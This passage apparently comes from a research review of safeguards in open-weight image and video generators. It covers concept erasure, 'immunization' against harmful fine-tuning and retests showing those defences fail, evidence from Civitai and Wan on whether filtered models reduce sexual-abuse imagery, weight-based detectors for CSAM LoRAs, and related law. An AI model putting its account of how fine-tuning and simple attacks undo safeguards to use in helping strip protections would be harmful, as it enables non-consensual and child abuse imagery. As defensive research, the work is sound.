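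The method may still help in practice, as the next table shows. Aladawi and colleagues erased two concepts with ESD-u, then fine-tuned the model in up to ten stages on pictures of other things. They counted a concept as having returned if a classifier found it in at least 30 per cent of the images and the images also matched their prompts well enough. The figures in brackets are the highest percentages of images in which the classifier found the concept at any stage.

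| Erased concept | ESD-u alone | With projection | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | returned at stage 6 (71.4) | did not return (28.6) | returned at stage 7 (35.2) |
| Golf ball | returned at stage 1 (75.0) | returned at stage 4 (40.0) | did not return (22.5) |

The Van Gogh result is weaker than it looks because 28.6 per cent is only just below the threshold. Projection did not change when golf balls returned after ESD-x had erased them, and it couldn't help where UCE had failed to erase them. Projection takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning, and uses less than a third of the memory.

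For the ESD models, the benefit may come from the 100 extra steps rather than the projection, because those steps also continue the erasure and might delay a concept's return on their own. Checking this would require giving another model the same extra steps without the projection. More importantly, the fine-tuning pictures never deliberately showed the erased concept, so the experiment measures only stability under harmless fine-tuning, for two concepts on one 2022 model. Although the developer applies the method, it has so far been tested only against fine-tuning that might restore a concept by accident.

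### When the real attack differs from the simulated one

Developers can't simulate every way of fine-tuning a model, because an attacker chooses the images and captions, which weights to train, how far each step moves them and how long to continue. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters by retesting IMMA, MIMA, which is a version of IMMA for several concepts, and CLAMP, a 2026 method designed to withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

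They fine-tuned immunized versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on artists' styles, first much as the developers had and then with changes to the images or captions, the training procedure or the starting weights. They measured protection as

protection = 100 × (S_original − S_immunized) / S_original

where S is the similarity between the fine-tuned model's pictures and reference pictures in the artist's style. If the unprotected model reaches 0.70 and the immunized one 0.56, the protection is 20. Zero means that immunization made no difference. Unrelated pictures also have some similarity, so the scale doesn't reach 100 in practice, and a model can visibly fail to learn a style with a score of only 20.

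The table shows average protection, calculated from the published results, under the original kind of fine-tuning and under the single change that reduced protection most.

| Defence | Fine-tuning as in the original tests | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 9.2 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | −5.3 |

The negative figure means the immunized models learned the styles slightly better than the unprotected ones. Li and colleagues also checked that protection hadn't fallen just because the changes made the unprotected model worse. Under the change that weakened protection most, the unprotected model's results barely changed, while those of the immunized models improved considerably.

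CLAMP held up best, keeping about a third of its protection on average and nearly two thirds for one of the five artists. "Cannot reliably protect" is therefore fair, but "doesn't protect" would be too strong. When Li and colleagues let the developer anticipate a change and include it in the simulation, the models were still less protected against that change than against the original kind of fine-tuning.

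The study is the best available outside check on these methods. Chris Thomas worked on both CLAMP and the retest, so it isn't fully independent, but that connection would hardly bias the results against CLAMP. The main limitation for image generators is that the study tested only artists' styles, and nudity might be easier or harder to relearn. Li and colleagues didn't retest GIFT, which may be less closely tied to a particular attack because it doesn't simulate one. Abdalla and colleagues found that GIFT blocked both LoRA and the other form of fine-tuning they tried, but they developed the method and chose both attacks themselves.

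Testing many attacks doesn't solve the problem either. If a defence survives 300 fine-tuning runs drawn at random from a large collection, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail against no more than 1 per cent of that collection. But an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. They can search for the attacks that work, and they may use a method that wasn't in the collection.

Casper and colleagues find a similar gap between developers' results and outside tests across the wider field, which mostly studies language models. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, because a step usually processes several examples. At eight per step, 4,000 examples take 500 steps. But Casper and colleagues also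 point out that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, the weakness that Li and colleagues measured.

Developers rarely publish such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

There is also little evidence about how well immunization works on newer image generators. All the immunization experiments on image generators described here used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which have a U-Net. *Erased, But Not Forgotten (2025)* reports that light fine-tuning restored concepts erased from FLUX, a flow-matching transformer, so these models need tamper resistance too. Developers could try immunization on them, but results from a small U-Net may not carry over.

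### What 2,500 steps cost

Even if GIFT's result held against every kind of fine-tuning, 2,500 steps would be a very low barrier. If each step takes one second on a single graphics card, the whole run takes about 42 minutes. Stable Diffusion 1.x's developers report in its model card that the original training took 150,000 GPU hours, well above the tens of thousands that Creţu and colleagues report. To reach the target of making an attack take as much GPU time as training from scratch, a defence would have to hold for 540 million steps at that speed, 216,000 times as many.

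One second per step is an assumption, and the hardware would differ, but even at ten seconds per step, the original training would have taken 21,600 times as long as the attack. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they question whether current methods can impose a meaningful barrier.

The number of steps doesn't account for all of the attacker's work. They also need suitable images, and may have to try several approaches before one works. A search of 100 runs at 42 minutes each would take 70 hours, which would put off a casual user. That would still be less than 0.1 per cent of the original training time, and only one person has to do it if they share the result.

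The 2,500 steps are also a minimum, because the test stopped before the model had relearned the content. Relearning it could take 3,000 steps or 3 million. Longer tests would take little compute and would provide much more information about tamper resistance than another comparison at a few hundred steps.

### The experience with language models

Researchers have studied tamper resistance more in language models, with similar results. TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) uses the two-level design. At each step it simulates harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights to reduce this, while a second term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were. The team reported that the safeguard survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026)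 found that methods simpler than fine-tuning could get harmful answers from models protected by TAR or a similar safeguard, with success rates from 16 to 96 per cent.

A later method looks for plateaus, regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the error on harmful data, so training has little indication of how to reduce that error. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers (2026)* reports that this hinders harmful fine-tuning while mostly preserving the model's usefulness. It also says that protection may weaken when the harmful data differ from those the developer used, and that stronger fine-tuning can still reduce safety.

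### Can a model resist one kind of fine-tuning and allow the rest?

Immunization is useful only if people can still adapt the model for other purposes, because a developer who didn't care about that could keep the weights private.

The case for thinking that this is possible rests on geometry. Different subjects change a model's weights in different directions, so a developer might make learning slow in some directions and leave the others alone. Zheng and colleagues tried this with image classifiers in 2025, using the condition number:

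κ = largest curvature / smallest curvature

In the earlier picture of the training error as a bowl, κ is 1 if the bowl is round and large if the bowl is stretched into a long, narrow valley. Training has to take small steps to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the valley floor. If the steepest direction sets the step size, each step removes a fraction 1/κ of the remaining distance in the shallowest direction. After 100 steps, 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the distance, or about 0.003 per cent, is left if κ is 10, compared with about 90 per cent if κ is 1,000. Zheng and colleagues' method raises κ for the forbidden task and keeps it low for the original one.

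GIFT's results support the same view, since its models kept learning harmless subjects but failed to learn sexual content. If researchers can achieve this for 2,500 steps, it is at least possible in principle, and better methods might make it last longer.

The opposing argument is that slow learning in one direction depends on how somebody trains the model, and the calculation with κ assumes a particular training procedure. When Li and colleagues used another standard procedure, the average protection of Zheng and colleagues' method across four classification tasks fell from about 17 to 7. A developer who releases the weights can't control which procedure others use. Also, a model that can learn to draw swimmers, statues and medical illustrations has to represent bodies and skin well, and it needs much the same abilities to draw nudity. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that immunization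 may do the most damage to safe content that looks like unsafe content.

The two sides can both be right about different concepts. It is probably much easier to block golf balls without affecting landscapes than to block nudity without affecting anatomy. Researchers could measure this by immunizing a model against one subject, then comparing how many training steps it needs to learn that subject and a series of harmless ones, ranging from very different to nearly identical. If learning slowed just as much for the closest harmless subjects, the developer would know that the protection also impedes legitimate fine-tuning on them.

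Part of the NCII problem has no technical solution. Fine-tuning a model on someone's face is the same operation whether that person wants a portrait or a stranger wants to humiliate them, and the photographs may be identical, so no choice of weights can allow one use and prevent the other. A developer could immunize the model against learning any new face, but that would end a popular and mostly harmless use. Immunizing it against learning nudity would also affect artists who draw from life.

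## Whether imperfect safeguards reduce misuse

Nobody has shown that any of these safeguards can hold off a patient person who has the weights. Some people conclude that developers needn't bother adding them to new models. Kamachee and colleagues, who reject this conclusion, call it the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It has three premises:

1. Image generators with weak safeguards are already public, and nobody can recall them.
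2. Anyone who wants to make abusive images can find and use one of them.
3. The old models serve this purpose as well as a new one would.

If all three are true, a safer release does not reduce misuse, because the people it blocks will make the same images with an older model.

### Who can use the old models

Unsafe models certainly are public. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes models stripped of their safeguards as widely available online.

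It is less clear that everyone can use open-weight models. Running one at home takes some skill, a suitable computer and some idea of what to download, and the misuse of Grok suggests that even this much effort had been holding many people back. Open-weight models that could produce sexual images of real people had been public for over three years when X users got Grok's image-editing button in December 2025, yet the button led to mass misuse within days. If everyone who wanted such images could already make them easily, the button should have changed little. Some of the people who misused it would otherwise have used another tool, and some probably just copied what they saw others doing on X, but a little effort is most likely to stop people who act on a whim.

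Kamachee and colleagues make a similar point about teenagers with little technical skill, and cite research on online piracy, including a 2023 finding that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. The research also measured the effect of making pirated copies harder to find, not of making films harder to copy, so it supports action by the websites that distribute models more directly than it supports safeguards inside the weights.

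The third premise is the weakest, because people move to new models when better ones appear. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image-generation LoRAs on a large hosting platform. Of these, 68.7 per cent were for FLUX models, 18.5 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL and only 4 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The survey covered LoRAs of every kind, so it doesn't show what people who make abusive images prefer, but they presumably want realism as much as anyone else.

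New models can also do things that older ones could not. Kamachee and colleagues quote the IWF's report of a 26,362 per cent rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. A rise that large means that analysts found very few such videos in 2024, before video generators improved, even though offenders already had image generators.

The argument is therefore too sweeping, at least for models that are much better than their predecessors. It could still be right about a particular model, but finding out requires evidence about what people do when a developer releases a safer one.

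### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The most striking evidence comes from Civitai, a website where people share modified models and the images they make with them. Kamachee and colleagues call it by far the most prominent site for models that specialize in sexual content. They compared three generations of Stable Diffusion there. Stability AI trained version 1 on largely unfiltered web images and filtered sexual images out of the data for version 2. The technical report on version XL doesn't mention sexual images in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company included them again.

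The table gives the total number of results for three search terms for sexual content and the number of modified models that Civitai tagged as sexual.

| Version | First released | Search hits for sexual content | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL | July 2023 | over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

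The true difference in search hits is probably larger, because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. Three searches therefore can't total more than 300,000, and the figure for XL appears to be this maximum. One of the searches for version 1 also reached the limit. On the other hand, an image that matched all three terms would count three times.

Another possible explanation for the gap in sexual models is that people disliked version 2 in general. Dividing the number of sexual models by the ratio in the table's last column gives about 75,700 harmless models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. Version 1 had 81 times as many harmless models as version 2 and 199 times as many sexual ones. General unpopularity accounts for most of the gap in sexual models, leaving a factor of about two and a half specific to sexual content.

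The gap in images is harder to explain this way. Version 1 had at least 2.4 hits for sexual content per harmless model, and version 2 had 0.14, still a 17-fold difference. The adjustment is crude because it compares images with models, but it suggests that version 2 produced fewer sexual images than expected from its low popularity alone.

The filter may also have caused some of version 2's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content". If many people left for that reason, their departure is part of the filter's effect rather than a rival explanation. But another user complained that the model was also bad at depicting celebrities and artists' styles, and Stability AI had changed the text encoder at the same time. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in architecture or user preferences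 may have contributed.

The other, more serious rival explanation is that people who wanted sexual images may have stayed with version 1 and later moved to XL. If they did, filtering version 2 changed which model they used without reducing the number of images they made, which is what the cat-out-of-the-bag argument predicts. The comparison can't rule this out, because it measures each model's use and not the total.

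For the same reason, it doesn't show how much the filter would have achieved if version 1 had never existed. Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning undoes this kind of protection, yet hardly anyone on Civitai published a sexual version of the filtered model. Users may have found fine-tuning it too hard, or not bothered because version 1 already did what they wanted.

The data do indicate that people who made sexual images gained almost nothing from Stability AI's newest models between November 2022 and July 2023. If the company had filtered XL as well, these people would have had to fine-tune it, find another developer's model or keep using one from 2022. Some would have done so, but a safeguard that delays higher-quality abusive images by a year or two still spares some victims. We don't know how many of the images involved real people, because Kamachee and colleagues counted all sexual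 content and assumed it was a reasonable stand-in for NCII.

### Wan 2.1

Wan 2.1, a video generator from Alibaba, is an apparent counterexample. Its technical report says in one sentence that Alibaba scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. Many people still use modified versions of Wan to make sexual videos.

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video generators, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. The table shows the Wan 2 family's percentage share of the search results for all ten families.

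| What the search counted | Share of harmless results | Share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of models in six Reddit forums | 15.8 | 40.1 |
| Models on Civitai and an archive of its models | 41.2 | 62.0 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6 | 94.1 |

The last row suggests that much of Wan's popularity for sexual content reflects its overall popularity. Nearly everyone who posted videos made with these models on Civitai used Wan, whatever the videos showed. Its larger share of sexual results in the other two rows suggests that people who wanted sexual content were also especially drawn to it. The counts combine Wan 2.1 with its successor, Wan 2.2, so they don't isolate the model whose filter Alibaba described.

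Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't appear to have been a strong safeguard. It may have let too much through, or it may have worked until other people fine-tuned the model. Alibaba hasn't published enough detail to tell which, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions. Testing the original Wan 2.1 and the modified versions with ordinary prompts would help. If the original seldom produces nudity and the modified versions often do, the filter worked and fine-tuning undid it.

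Wan and Stable Diffusion 2 may have fared differently because their users had different alternatives. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 already had a popular unfiltered model, so they had little reason to modify the new one. Wan was so much more popular than its alternatives that modifying it was probably worth the trouble. Two cases can't establish a rule, but this explanation is plausible. It is awkward for developers because safeguards matter most on the best models, which people will also work hardest to modify.

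Better reporting would provide more cases to compare. None of the ten developers reported any safeguard added after training, and none reported testing its model under harmful fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one short reply. They searched only for reports in English, so they may have missed some.

### Model-sharing sites

One person can undo a safeguard and publish the modified model for everyone else. How much the safeguard reduces misuse therefore depends partly on the websites that host such models, which can still act when the developer no longer can.

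Civitai is a major part of this system. By its own count, users trained 446,000 LoRAs there in 2024. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to depict real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite the technology news site 404 Media, which called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual sexual images.

People then organized to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and reupload them to Hugging Face. The models broke Hugging Face's rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

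Civitai's ban may have reduced misuse even though people re-uploaded the models elsewhere, because anyone who had relied on Civitai's search page now had to find out where the models had gone. To measure the effect, we would need to know how many models Civitai removed, how often people had downloaded them, and how often they downloaded the copies. If downloads fell by 90 per cent, the ban prevented a lot of misuse even though thousands of models survived. The re-uploads also show that one site's rules are much less effective if another large site is slow to enforce its own.

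Many suspicious models remain on Civitai and Hugging Face. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words often associated with NCII and CSAM and found more than 29,000 models. They acknowledge that such a word in a model's name doesn't prove what the model is for, and some of the words are ordinary.

A site that relies on names and descriptions will also miss models, because uploaders write the names and descriptions themselves. Only 21 per cent of the LoRAs in Africa and colleagues' survey came with a detailed record of their training, so a site has to examine the other models themselves to find out what they do. It can't test a model for CSAM by generating images and looking at them, because that would be illegal in the United States and many other countries.

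### Auditing a model without generating images

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found a way around this. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston University and Thorn, and its lead author also led the study that named concept resurgence. Their method, Gaussian probing, checks whether somebody trained a LoRA directly on a harmful kind of content:

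1. The auditor adds the LoRA to its base model and gives the model random noise with no prompt.
2. The model runs its usual denoising steps. At each step, the auditor records the activations of one or more inner layers.
3. The auditor repeats this with other random noise and averages the results into a single list of numbers, the LoRA's signature.
4. A simple classifier, trained on the signatures of LoRAs whose content is already known, decides which kind this one most resembles.

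The decoder never turns the latent into a picture, so no image exists at any point. With m samples of noise and T denoising steps, the signature is

signature = (1 / mT) × Σ Σ Hₜ(νⱼ)

where Hₜ(νⱼ) stands for the activations at step t for noise sample νⱼ. If a layer had only two activations, harmless LoRAs might have signatures near (0.2, 0.5) and harmful ones near (0.6, 0.1), and the classifier would draw a line between the two groups.

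The researchers tested the method on LoRAs made for generating CSAM, which were held by authorized organizations. The researchers did not possess these LoRAs or see any abuse images. They compared the CSAM LoRAs with about 1,000 harmless and adult-content LoRAs from Civitai. The method identified all 18 of the CSAM LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev.

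The method missed none of the harmful LoRAs. This is 100 per cent recall, though Zewe calls it 100 per cent accuracy in MIT's own news report, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The method also wrongly flagged some harmless LoRAs, at a rate of 4.21 per cent for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged 1.90 per cent of the adult-content LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev as CSAM, though Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these flags were correct.

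A false-alarm rate of 4.21 per cent is a serious problem when harmful files are rare. Suppose a site receives 100,000 new LoRAs, 100 of them for CSAM. Even if the method finds all 100, it will also flag about 4,200 others, so only one flagged file in 43 will be harmful. The site can't check the flagged files by generating images. It could hold them back while it examines the uploader's other files, or pass them to an authorized organization, but both options take work. The false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent for the two Stable Diffusion models.

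The perfect recall is also uncertain because the sample contained only 18 harmful LoRAs. A method that missed 15 per cent of harmful LoRAs would still find all 18 about one time in 20. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they aren't claiming near-perfect detection in practice. The method applies only to LoRAs trained directly on harmful material, not to harmful models made by combining several LoRAs or merging models, and the researchers haven't yet shown that it works on base models. They tested one way of disguising a LoRA, which didn't reduce the method's performance on adult content, but an uploader could try others.

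Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, developed a second method that doesn't run the model at all. They look for the direction in which the LoRA's change to the weights, BA, pushes a layer's output most strongly. In the simplest case, the change can be written as

BA = γwaᵀ

where a represents the input that activates the change, w is what the change adds to the output, and γ is its strength. If w is (0.6, 0.8), doubling γ doubles the push but leaves its direction the same. The direction therefore contains information about the subject of the LoRA, however strong the LoRA is. Africa and colleagues collect these directions across layers and give them to a simple classifier.

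The classifier was trained and tested only on harmless LoRAs, using the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits as a stand-in for CSAM. It scored 0.993 on a measure of how often it ranks a random LoRA from the right age group above one from another group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When LoRAs had learned age only in connection with a hidden trigger word, the score fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children. The classifier made no confident errors on 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

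This detector recognizes children but not abuse, so it would respond in much the same way to a parent's LoRA for making birthday cards of a daughter as to the child-related part of a CSAM LoRA. A site would therefore also need a detector for sexual content. Africa and colleagues haven't tested that combination on harmful LoRAs. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector, and withheld the details.

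Even so, the two methods solve a problem that had made routine screening for CSAM models almost impossible. They work best when a site uses them alongside other evidence to choose which files to hold back and investigate. They don't help with files that people exchange privately unless investigators obtain those files.

### The law on modified models

Most laws on abusive images apply to the images, but some now also apply to the model. The UK's Crime and Policing legislation makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM. Because this includes adapted models, it can cover someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose open-weight model for this purpose. It does not cover a general-purpose model that somebody could misuse but nobody has made or adapted for CSAM.

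The EU's ban on systems for making CSAM or undressing people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, so as of October 2026 nobody can enforce it. The ban clearly covers an app or a Hugging Face Space that undresses people. It is less clear whether the ban covers a LoRA file alone, because the AI Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

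A recent US appeals ruling limits what the government can do about images kept at home. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the Seventh Circuit's opinion of 25 August 2026. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that made it better at depicting genitals, and made hundreds of sexual images of children who don't exist. The court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing obscene images at home.

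The court in Anderegg's case relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected the government's arguments for treating sexual images of imaginary children like records of real abuse. The government repeated those arguments against Anderegg, and the judges considered themselves bound by *Ashcroft*. Two of the three judges said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court because generated images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs.

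The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The government had conceded that the images showed no real child, and an earlier Supreme Court decision allows states to punish people for possessing images of real children, even at home. The court also didn't consider whether the law could prohibit possession of the modified model.

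How the case began may matter more than the ruling for judging safeguards. Investigators learned of Anderegg because Meta reported an Instagram message. The law is therefore most likely to deter people where a model or an image passes through a company that can detect and report it.

Some laws also give developers a reason to add imperfect safeguards. Under Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards". A court would then have to consider whether the developer took sensible precautions, not only whether someone got past them.

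### What each side should accept as evidence

As with training-data filtering, much of the disagreement is about which attackers matter. Whether a determined attacker can succeed is only part of what decides how many people make abusive images:

people who succeed = people tempted × share who try × share of those who succeed

Suppose 10,000 people are tempted to misuse an image generator. If making an image takes one click, half of them might try and nearly all of those might succeed, or about 5,000 people. If it takes an evening's work, perhaps 2 per cent try and half of those succeed, or 100 people. The safeguard prevents 98 per cent of the misuse even though it doesn't stop the most determined people. If one of the 100 then publishes an easy-to-use modified model, the number could climb back towards 5,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

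The time, money and skill that independent testers need to undo a safeguard show how well it would resist determined attackers. If a repeatable attack needs little of these, the model isn't secure. A low number of sexual images on Civitai doesn't show otherwise, because a capable offender doesn't need to publish anything there.

Laboratory attacks aren't enough to establish how many people succeed in misusing a model. If abusive images decline across all models and sites after a safer release or a ban, sceptics should accept that such measures reduce misuse. Supporters of safeguards should reconsider if people merely switch models and the total stays the same. Researchers could also ask investigators which model offenders had used and whether those offenders had tried others first.

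Civitai's ban is probably the best opportunity for such a study, because it began at a known time and affected thousands of models at once. Researchers would need Civitai's pre-May 2025 download records for the banned models and Hugging Face's later download records for the copies. Both companies could provide these records without revealing where any model is now.
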